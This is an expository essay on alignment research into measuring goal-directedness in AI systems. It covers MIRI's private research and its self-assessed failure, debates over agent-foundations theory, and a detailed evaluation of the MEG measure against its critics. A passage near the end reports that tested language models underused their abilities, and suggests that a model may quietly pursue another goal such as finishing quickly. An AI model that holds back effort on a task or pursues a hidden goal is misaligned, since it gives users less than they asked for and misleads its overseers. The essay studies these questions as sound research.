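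Somebody suggested that finding an optimizer of a given strength should take the same amount of optimization in any environment. If that were true, we might be able to limit the strength of a trained system by limiting its training. A reader objected that this could hold only for perfectly general optimizers, which humans are not. The rule would therefore not apply to a system that is very good at some tasks and poor at others.

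None of these definitions gives the engineer her guarantee, but they are some progress. They let her describe a loophole exactly, so she can now explain why the 10-bit limit doesn't protect her.

### MIRI's judgment of its own research

In 2018 Soares listed what he considered MIRI's successes in removing confusion. They included the understanding that AI accidents are an important risk, early descriptions of problems such as corrigibility (roughly, making an AI accept correction), new theories of decision-making, and logical induction. He acknowledged that machine learning researchers weren't using logical induction or the decision theories, but he thought these weren't meant for them to use. He also said he repeatedly met people who had read some of MIRI's papers and deeply misunderstood why MIRI was doing the research.

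This is a poor result for the papers if we judge them by whether other people can use their definitions. Soares instead thought that outsiders would lose little from the withholding of research, since they were getting so little from his explanations.

MIRI had recently decided to keep most new results private unless somebody specifically decided to release them. Soares gave several reasons. Writing for outsiders takes time, and the institute was in a hurry. Half-formed ideas wouldn't be much use to other people. A better understanding of optimization might also help people build dangerous systems sooner.

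Soares illustrated this last worry with two pieces of mathematics. *Interval arithmetic* keeps track of rounding errors by calculating with upper and lower bounds. If a number is between 4 and 9, for instance, its square root is between 2 and 3. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing a similar insight about AI would be safe. Probability theory, by contrast, helped researchers discover machine learning. He didn't think anyone could tell in advance which of the two a new insight would resemble.

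MIRI's researchers also found that they thought more freely in private. Some had been avoiding ideas because they would first have had to consider whether publishing them was safe. In a comment on Bensinger's post, Ben Pace supported the policy with the example of the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who said three years of working alone had given him confidence in his ability.

Soares expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit researchers, get useful criticism and show donors what they were paying for. A doctoral student working on related problems commented that it would be frustrating to duplicate insights MIRI already had. John Maxwell suggested having several independent teams, as NASA has done with software, because they are unlikely to overlook the same flaw.

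The policy also made it impossible to test for transfer. If nobody outside the institute can read a definition, we can't find out whether outsiders agree on new cases or can use it. MIRI had to judge its own progress, and in 2018 its judgment was very favorable. Soares wrote that none of the people involved expected the new research to stall soon, and that some hoped it might eventually make progress possible on all the basic problems of alignment.

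Two years later, he wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope for it to keep it as their main work. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported less concrete progress than the institute had expected.

The failure Soares described was limited to the private research that MIRI began in 2017, which aimed to find new foundations for optimization that didn't depend on gradient descent. He wasn't withdrawing logical induction or the other results on his list. Many people at MIRI still had some hope for the underlying theory. Soares gave up partly because the work was too slow for a field he believed had a deadline, but slow work can still remove confusion.

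Even so, the researchers who knew the work best had misjudged how it would go, and their later statements show that they could learn little from the failure. Soares didn't know whether MIRI had carried out the research badly, the subject was too hard or the theory was wrong. Independent teams might have helped him find out. Their success with the same theory would probably have meant that MIRI had carried out the research badly, while a counterexample would have meant that the theory was wrong.

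MIRI (2024) was bleaker in its mission and strategy update. It wrote that the whole field had made little progress, "including at MIRI", compared with what it thought humanity needed, and that it would now prioritize policy and public communication. In June, MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave to continue as independent researchers. At the end of the year, MIRI (2024) called on governments to suspend frontier AI research, though it still supported some alignment work.

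We shouldn't conclude much about self-assessment in general from one institute, and MIRI deserves credit for reporting the failure plainly, since few outsiders could have discovered it. But a researcher's sincere feeling of becoming less confused is weak evidence that a definition works, even when the researcher is careful and has a lot to lose by being wrong.

### Four accounts of how theory should help

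To test whether people can use a theory, we have to know what they want to use it for. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, found that researchers disagreed about this for MIRI's theoretical work on agents, known as "highly reliable agent designs". Rice and Manheim identified four arguments for the work. The arguments differ on what somebody should eventually be able to do.

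| Argument | Who would use the theory | What they should be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Safety researchers | Understand some ways in which an AI might fail |
| Deconfusion | Developers of advanced AI | Avoid, notice and fix problems by thinking more clearly |
| Precise specification | People building an AI from the ground up | Build at least one system that they understand and can trust |
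| Prediction | People studying any advanced AI | Predict roughly how it will act, however somebody built it |

Prediction requires much more of a theory than precise specification does. A theory can be used for specification if it works for one system that its users designed themselves, but for prediction it has to work for every system, including those whose builders don't understand them.

Deconfusion is the least demanding argument for making this research a priority, because even an imprecise theory might help. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if people can build on it for at least two levels. Shah objected that an imprecise theory can't support enough further steps. Suppose a definition leads to a better concept, which leads to a better training method, and so on through five steps. If each step has an 80% chance of working, the whole chain works about a third of the time, and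 at 50% per step, about 3% of the time. Shah expected that MIRI's theories would never be that precise, and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, suspected that good reasoning is too messy for an elegant theory to describe.

Others doubted that even a precise theory would help. Daniel Dewey, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, pointed to AIXI, an exact mathematical description of an ideal agent that doesn't seem to have been applicable to real AI systems. Richard Ngo objected that work on existing machine learning systems also removes confusion and might do so better.

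In some of these disputes, the two sides were arguing about different things. Rice and Manheim noted that critics seemed to attribute the prediction argument to MIRI, but Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had made it. Wentworth had made it, but he didn't work there. A critic could therefore show that a theory fails to predict the behavior of arbitrary systems, and its defenders could reply that they had only wanted to think more clearly. The same can happen with a definition of optimization if its author never says who should be able to do what with it. Whatever a critic shows the definition can't do, the author can reply that it was meant for something else.

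### Work that nobody can use yet

A definition may also be sound for years before anyone but its author can use it. Soares argued that Faraday didn't need to promote his notebooks if he expected somebody to distill them eventually. Similarly, a commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy update, discussing Newton, Darwin and Einstein, wrote that conceptual progress often looks to outsiders like "that person is doing some weird thing over there" until a single work makes it clear to everybody.

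This is a serious objection, but people remember these examples because the ideas succeeded, and have forgotten most of the strange private theories that led nowhere. Suppose ten out of a hundred such theories are sound, and that after five years outsiders can use half of the sound ones and seem able to use 5% of the unsound ones. The chance that a theory is sound then rises from 10% to about 53% if outsiders seem able to use it, and falls to about 5.5% if they don't. The figures are invented, but they show why passing this test should change our minds more than failing it early does.

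Faraday is also a less convincing example than he seems. Other scientists could repeat his experiments long before Maxwell wrote down any equations. Faraday showed in 1831 that moving a magnet near a coil of wire produces a current. The following year, the instrument maker Hippolyte Pixii built a generator on this principle, and he didn't need to understand Faraday's lines of force to do it.

We can therefore ask for less than a finished theory. Someone who proposes a new definition could name one thing that a careful reader should be able to do with it, and by what date. If Soares had published a few of the short-term feats that people at MIRI counted as signs of progress, outsiders could have checked in 2020 whether the institute had achieved them, even if most of the research had stayed private.

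## A full assessment of one measure: maximum entropy goal-directedness

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. We say a chess program wants to win because this predicts its moves much better than anything most of us could work out from its code. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a measure, MEG, which scores a decision by how well a given utility function predicts it.

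MEG settles two of the questions in our sample record by stipulation. Goal-directedness is always relative to a goal, because we can't calculate a score without a utility function or a set of candidates. It also depends on behavior alone, so AlphaGo's network gets the same score with or without its search if it plays the same moves.

### Scoring a mouse

A mouse starts in the middle of a grid. It sees cheese on the left or on the right, with equal probability, and goes toward it 80% of the time. The utility function gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

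We first draw a causal diagram, which shows what affects what. The position of the cheese affects the mouse's choice, and the two together determine whether the mouse gets the cheese. We label the choice as the decision.

We then need to know what behavior the utility function predicts. A clumsy mouse can want cheese too, so expecting perfect choices would be too strict. For each average utility a mouse could achieve here, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random policy that achieves it. They rely on the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. A less random policy would add assumptions that the utility alone doesn't support.

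For a single decision, these model policies all have the same form:

probability of action *a* = e^(β × expected utility of *a*) / the sum of e^(β × expected utility) over all available actions

The number β measures how reliably the model chooses better actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and when β is large it nearly always takes the best action. A model mouse goes toward the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β), which equals 0.8 when β is ln 2, or about 0.69.

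This model predicts our mouse best. It gives the mouse's action a probability of 0.8 four times in five and 0.2 the rest of the time, so the average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing would get ln ½, or −0.69. MEG is the difference, 0.19 *nats* (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.

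The general formula is

MEG = the maximum, over all the model policies, of the average of [ln *m*(*d*) − ln(1/*k*)], summed over the decisions

where *m*(*d*) is the probability that the model gives to the action taken and *k* is the number of available actions. The published figures for the mouse agree with this formula. The one slip is in a label, which gives the model's expected utility as 0.8. That is its chance of success, and its expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

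The score of 0.19 covers only one choice. Over twenty choices, the goal-directed model typically assigns the mouse's actions about 47 times the probability that random guessing does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. A reader of Yudkowsky's post on optimization power had wanted a probability ratio of this kind.

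### What the proofs establish

MEG doesn't change if we add a constant to the utilities or multiply them by any number except zero. If we double the utilities, the best β halves and the predictions stay the same. Shimi's measure of goal-directedness failed this test, and so would a simpler version of MEG that fixed β at 1, as an older method for inferring goals from behavior in effect does. Our mouse would then score 0.17 with the original utilities and −0.125 with doubled ones. (The paper illustrates this problem with figures for the perfect mouse, then compares them with the 80% mouse's score of 0.19.)

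Since the multiplier can be negative, MEG gives the same score to a goal and its opposite. A mouse that runs *away* from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues note this in a footnote and say we could make the score negative when the system does worse than random, but they leave the sign out for simplicity.

They also prove that MEG is never below zero and never above the sum of ln *k* over all decisions. A system with a unique best policy reaches the upper limit by following it. The limit grows with the number of decisions, so our 80% mouse scores 1.9 over ten separate trials, more than a perfect mouse scores in one. We therefore can't use raw scores to compare a chess program with a beaver.

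A third result is that a system scores zero for any outcome it can't affect. If the mouse's choice makes no difference, every policy has the same average utility. The most random of these policies is a coin toss, which predicts no better than random guessing.

These three results show that the formula has properties its designers wanted. Their theorem on "pseudo-terminal goals" comes closer to a discovery. Suppose a woman's actions today affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow. The theorem then implies that she scores at least as high for some goal about tomorrow as for any goal about next week. The proof gives each possible state of the world tomorrow the average value of the weeks that could follow it. We therefore don't need to look arbitrarily far ahead to find evidence of a distant goal.

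The theorem is a modest result, however, because it applies only when the record of tomorrow is complete enough. Suppose a camera shows only which side the mouse ends up on. A perfect mouse ends up on each side half the time, so it scores 0 for any goal about its position. If the camera also shows where the cheese was, the mouse scores 0.69. The theorem still passes the three-part test for settling an open question, since somebody could reasonably have expected a patient agent to look aimless in the short run.

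### The cliff experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and gets a reward of 10 for being at the goal in the top right corner, −10 for being on a cliff that runs between the two corners, and −1 for being anywhere else. Wind pushes the agent one extra square toward the cliff with probability 0.3.

One experiment lengthened the goal from one square to four and scored the best policy for each length. It calculated MEG for the actual reward, then used a small neural network to search for the utility function that gave the highest score.

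| Squares in the goal | Score for the actual reward | Highest score found for any utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual reward falls as the goal gets easier, apart from a small rise at the end. This makes sense if MEG measures evidence, because more policies do well on an easy goal, so success is weaker evidence. The search can miss the best function, so its results are only lower bounds. This happened in the first row, where the actual reward scores higher than any function the network found.

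In the other experiment, the agent chose randomly some of the time. With one move in ten at random, it scored 2.4 for the actual reward and 26.1 for the best function found. With five in ten, it scored 0.20 and 2.9. Both scores are close to zero, as they should be, when nearly all the moves are random. But a fall from 37.8 to 2.4 seems very large for an agent that still makes the best move at least nine times in ten.

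### Choices with and without reasons

The large fall probably comes from an assumption that MEG takes from maximum entropy modeling, which is that agents make bigger mistakes less often. Suppose a mouse makes two choices, one worth ten crumbs and the other worth one, and gets each right 90% of the time. If we score the choices separately, each gets 0.37, for a total of 0.74. If we score them together, the total is only 0.46, because a single β has to fit both, and any positive β implies fewer mistakes on the ten-crumb choice. An agent that moves at random one time in ten does so as often beside a cliff as anywhere else, so the model predicts its behavior badly.

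This assumption about mistakes is reasonable for many animals and people, but it isn't the only one. MacDermott and colleagues mention an earlier measure by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, who assumed that agents err at a constant rate. The principle of maximum entropy favors the first assumption if average utility is the only thing we hold fixed. Someone who already knows how a system makes mistakes has no reason to accept that condition.

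MEG also inherits the assumption that a random agent gives every listed action the same probability, which causes the problem we met with the parcel robot. Suppose the mice reach the cheese as often as before, but we describe three separate routes to it and only one away from it. A random choice now leads to the cheese 75% of the time, so the perfect mouse's score drops from 0.69 to 0.29 and the 80% mouse's drops from 0.19 to 0.007. If we instead describe one route to the cheese and three away, the same mice score 1.39 and 0.67.

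Other parts of the formula have better support. Allowing for every level of competence means the measure can attribute a goal to a clumsy agent. Constraining only the average utility makes the scale of the utilities irrelevant. The paper justifies using logarithms mainly by custom in machine learning, but the stronger reason is that they make the scores for independent choices additive, which also supports their use in optimization power.

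The most important choice is what to include in the diagram. Any policy that never acts at random gets the maximum score for *some* goal about its own actions, such as "move left, then right, then right". MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals about other things, such as the state of the grid. They conclude that scoring a language model for goals about the text it writes wouldn't be very informative. But they give no general rule for choosing the variables, or for deciding which parts of a system make decisions. For example, a ball in a bowl gets a perfect score for reaching the bottom if we call "uphill or downhill" its decision.

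### The missing cheese, the stone and the black hole

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) contains the most detailed critique of MEG. The critique begins with cases where a system has nothing to choose between.

In the simplest case, there is no cheese in the grid. Every strategy is then equally good, so we can't tell a mouse looking for cheese from one wandering around. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that under this kind of definition "any agent is goal-directed toward anything outside of its influence".

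For MEG this is wrong, because the score for an outcome the mouse can't affect is zero. The paper acknowledges the proof in a footnote but replies that zero is also the highest score any behavior could get here, so all behaviors are equally goal-directed toward the cheese. They are equal in the sense that none of them provides any evidence that the mouse is pursuing the cheese.

A better version of the objection is that a hungry mouse searching an empty grid does seem to want cheese. It searches because cheese might be there, but MEG compares its behavior with what is actually there. If half the grids contain cheese, a mouse that always goes to any cheese it sees scores 0.35 on average instead of 0.69, although it wants cheese just as much. MacDermott and colleagues had already partly conceded this point by warning that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness.

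Next, Rajcic and Søgaard replace the mouse with a stone. The stone can't move, so its random behavior and its optimal behavior are the same. They present this as a step toward their next example and accept that the proof may already cover it. The proof does cover it if staying put is the stone's only available action, or if we say that its "choices" have no effect.

But suppose we list left, right and stay as actions, and the stone always stays. The model policies that are worst at getting cheese stay half the time and go the wrong way half the time. A random guess would stay only ⅓ of the time, so the stone scores ln(3/2), or about 0.41. With the same list, our 80% mouse scores 0.46. Adding a minus sign to the stone's score doesn't help much, because the stone would then appear to be avoiding cheese. We have to know before applying the formula that the stone can't move, so it is a more serious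 problem than the measure's inventors thought.

In the third case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in no matter which way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the mouse's MEG score depends on how we formalize its situation. If the utility function depends only on whether the mouse ends up in the black hole, all policies have the same average utility and the score is zero, even if the diagram shows the mouse's choice leading to different states along the way. If we search for the best utility function over all those states, the mouse may get a positive score, for example for falling in by the shorter route. That score seems a sensible answer to a different question.

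### How much detail a goal contains

Rajcic and Søgaard raise a harder problem about describing goals. They see no general way to tell whether a system is pursuing a goal or a more detailed version of the same goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese. It might want to eat the cheese now, have it for later, or just stop being hungry. Cream cheese may be enough to satisfy it, or legal ownership of the cheese.

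Sometimes we can tell two goals apart by changing the environment. If all the cheese is cheddar, "get cheese" and "get cheddar" make the same predictions and have the same score. Suppose we replace the cheddar with brie in half the trials, and the mouse still always goes to the cheese. "Get cheese" then scores 0.69, while "get cheddar" scores 0.35, because it predicts nothing when there is only brie. But there are endlessly many other descriptions to separate, and each may need its own experiment.

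When we don't change the environment, MEG tends to favor the more detailed goal. Suppose there are four doors with cheese behind two of them, and the mouse always picks the same cheese door. It scores 0.69 for "get cheese" and 1.39 for "get the cheese behind that door".

The cliff experiment shows the same effect. With a goal of four squares, the best policy scored 18.9 for the actual reward and 35.4 for the function found by the search. MacDermott and colleagues explain that the agent consistently heads for the nearest goal squares, so it looks strongly directed toward them. But if we blocked those squares, an agent with the best policy for the four-square goal would go to another goal square, which wouldn't serve the narrower goal. The higher score is therefore not a good reason to stop believing that the agent is pursuing the larger goal.

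MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in MEG. A score measures behavior in the situations the system actually meets, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference leads them to different parts of the environment. They suggest that deliberately changing the environment might distinguish true goals from those merely correlated with them, but leave this for future work.

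### Two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard also object that MEG treats the rest of the world as if it contained no other agents. They imagine two mice that can smell the cheese, see each other's decisions and move at the same time. Each mouse's decision then depends on the other's, so the diagram would need a loop, which this kind of causal diagram can't have.

The loop results partly from the paper's description of the case. Two mice that move at the same moment can't react to each other's current moves. If each reacts to the other's previous move, we can draw a separate decision for every step and there is no loop.

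A difficulty remains when the mice compete. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other must work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best policy depends on the other's. Game theorists look for pairs of policies in which neither mouse could do better by changing only its own, but Rajcic and Søgaard note that the amount of calculation this takes grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

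We can score one mouse without solving this game by treating the other mouse's actual policy as part of the environment. Suppose the first mouse runs the wrong way to lure the second, then doubles back to eat the cheese. If the second mouse's policy is to follow, the detour is a good way to get the cheese, so it counts toward the first mouse's MEG score. But we have to recalculate the score whenever the second mouse changes its policy, for example by learning to ignore the bluff. This seriously limits MEG in settings where people and AI systems keep adapting to one another.

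### Whether any measure could be objective

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from these cases that "goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively". In their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. They add that Dennett's approach, which MEG builds on, allows several equally good interpretations of one system, so anyone who adopts it has already given up on an objective measure.

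They are right that the score depends on the model, but this needn't make it a matter of opinion. Two people who use the same diagram, list of actions and utility function will both get 0.19 for our mouse unless one of them makes a mistake, which the other can point out. MEG is like velocity, which depends on the reference frame, except that we have no rule for choosing the list of actions or for converting a score from one list to another. The stone and the extra routes to the cheese support their conclusion better than the missing cheese does.

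Their practical advice is milder than their title. They accept that such measures may be useful tools, and ask researchers to state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings. They would rather study agents in realistic simulations and watch for features such as persistence. This would be valuable, but it doesn't avoid the problem, because an observer who reports persistence must still say what the agent keeps trying to do. They also admit that people may later use AI agents in ways that today's simulations don't cover.

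### Looking for goals inside a system

If behavior is compatible with many goals, we might look inside the system instead. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to recognize goal-directed systems by how someone could have produced them. We can pick a policy at random, or we can pick a random reward function and then find a good policy for it. The reward can also be *sparse*, meaning zero nearly everywhere, so that an agent has to plan further ahead. The paper defines a policy's goal-directedness as its probability under a more purposeful method divided by its probability under a less purposeful one.

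In practice, the researchers trained a classifier to guess which method produced a policy. If both methods are equally common and the classifier assigns a probability of 0.8 to the one that tends to produce goal-directed policies, the score is 0.8/0.2 = 4. They tested this on 10,000 random environments, each with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was whether a policy chose actions that left the state unchanged, which goal-directed policies tended to avoid.

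They then fine-tuned a language model, Llama-2-7B, on mathematics problems. Some versions learned from every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and others from only one or ten tokens chosen at random. A classifier trained on the models' *activations*, the numbers they compute while processing text, could still tell the versions apart when they had learned from a different set of problems. Xu and Rivera call these results preliminary. Their connection to goals is also unclear, because learning from one random token per text doesn't obviously make a model plan further ahead, and the classifier may only have detected the training method.

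Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this approach can work, because different systems may pursue the same goal by different internal means. A mouse may also search for something yellow without representing it as cheese, so part of its goal lies outside its head. To test the approach, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained a second program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance.

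This failure is weak evidence. The researchers admit that the choice of program may be to blame. Networks with very different weights can also behave identically, so we may learn more from activations, which Xu and Rivera used, than from weights. Sorting points into two groups is also a strange example of pursuing a goal.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to a reply in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, which cites both MEG and the critique. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, on navigating grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. It did worse in larger grids and in those with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no difference to its performance.

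They also tested whether it would pursue a useless object. When it needed a key to open a door, it always succeeded. When they removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistakes were moves toward the key. This test is a practical way to separate "reach the goal" from "collect the key and reach the goal", the kind of distinction Rajcic and Søgaard considered so difficult.

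Arghal and colleagues recovered a rough map of the grid from the model's activations, including approximate positions for the agent and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. So information about a goal can be read from inside a network, in at least one model on one kind of task. The map also suggests an answer to the case of the missing cheese. If we can read where an agent believes the goal is, we can judge its behavior against that belief as well as against the actual grid. But the researchers still had to decide which goals and beliefs to look for, so their results don't refute the argument about objectivity.

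### Separating effort from ability

Tom Everitt, who helped develop MEG, later argued that such measures confuse being motivated with being good at a task. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's abilities for a given goal:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

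Suppose one mouse has a perfect nose but goes toward the cheese only 80% of the time. Random choice would succeed half the time and full effort would always succeed, so the mouse scores (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Another mouse always follows its nose, but its nose is wrong 20% of the time. It also succeeds 80% of the time, but that is the best it can do with that nose, so it scores 1.

MEG can distinguish these mice too if the diagram includes what each one smells. The mouse with the bad nose always makes the best choice given what it smells, so its MEG is 0.69. Its MEG is 0.19 only if the diagram includes where the cheese is but leaves out the smell. The criticism is fair when we don't know what a system can perceive or do, which is usually the case with language models.

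Everitt and colleagues estimated a model's abilities by testing the parts of a task separately. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. Each measurement of a block was noisy, but the model could measure it any number of times. They first tested how accurately the model could measure one block's height when that was its only task, then calculated how tall a tower it could build if it measured the blocks that accurately.

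Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then moved on after measuring each one once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and telling one of them to "really go for it" helped only a little.

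These models are now old, so the ranking matters less than the method. The method works only for tasks that divide into parts, and it assumes that a model tries harder on the parts than on the whole. It also measures only how hard a model works toward the goal in its instructions. A model that stops taking measurements early may be pursuing another goal very effectively, such as finishing quickly.

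This approach gives no score for the stone or the black hole, although Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that it might deal with both. The formula divides zero by zero when full effort does no better than random choice. MEG handles the black hole better, giving it a score of zero.

### Verdicts

| Check | Verdict on MEG | Evidence that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Does it address the recorded confusion? | Partly. It makes the goal explicit but doesn't separate a thermostat from a ball in a bowl. | A rule for deciding which parts of a system make decisions |
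| Does it survive renaming, and does it exclude anything? | Yes, if we leave the system's own actions out of its possible goals | Proof that goals about other things also fit nearly every policy |
| Is it free of arbitrary choices? | No. The list of actions and the model of mistakes can change the score a great deal. | Tests in which systems keep the same ranking under many reasonable lists and models |
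| Does it withstand counterexamples? | It handles the missing cheese and the black hole, but the stone only if we know that it can't move. | A method for finding out what a system could have done |
| Should it overrule intuition? | Not about which goal a system has | Cases in which the higher-scoring goal predicts behavior better after the environment changes |
| Does it settle an open question? | One modest question, about distant and nearby goals | A theorem linking high scores to behavior in new environments |
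| Can other people use it? | They can calculate it, but it hasn't yet become a common tool. | Separate teams scoring the same system alike and predicting a failure from the score |

The last verdict is the least certain, because MEG is recent. MacDermott and colleagues presented it at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in December 2024 and published their code. Readers can reproduce the mouse's score, correct the small slips in the paper and work out what the formula implies for cases invented by its critics. They couldn't do this if the formula only restated an intuition. But Xu and Rivera, Everitt and colleagues, and Arghal and colleagues all used other measures in their experiments with language models.

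MEG is therefore more than a relabeling, but it is still a proxy for goal-directedness. The most useful next test would be to score several agents in one set of environments, move them to another set, and check whether the highest-scoring goals still predict the agents' behavior. If they don't, we could conclude from a high score only that the goal describes past behavior well.
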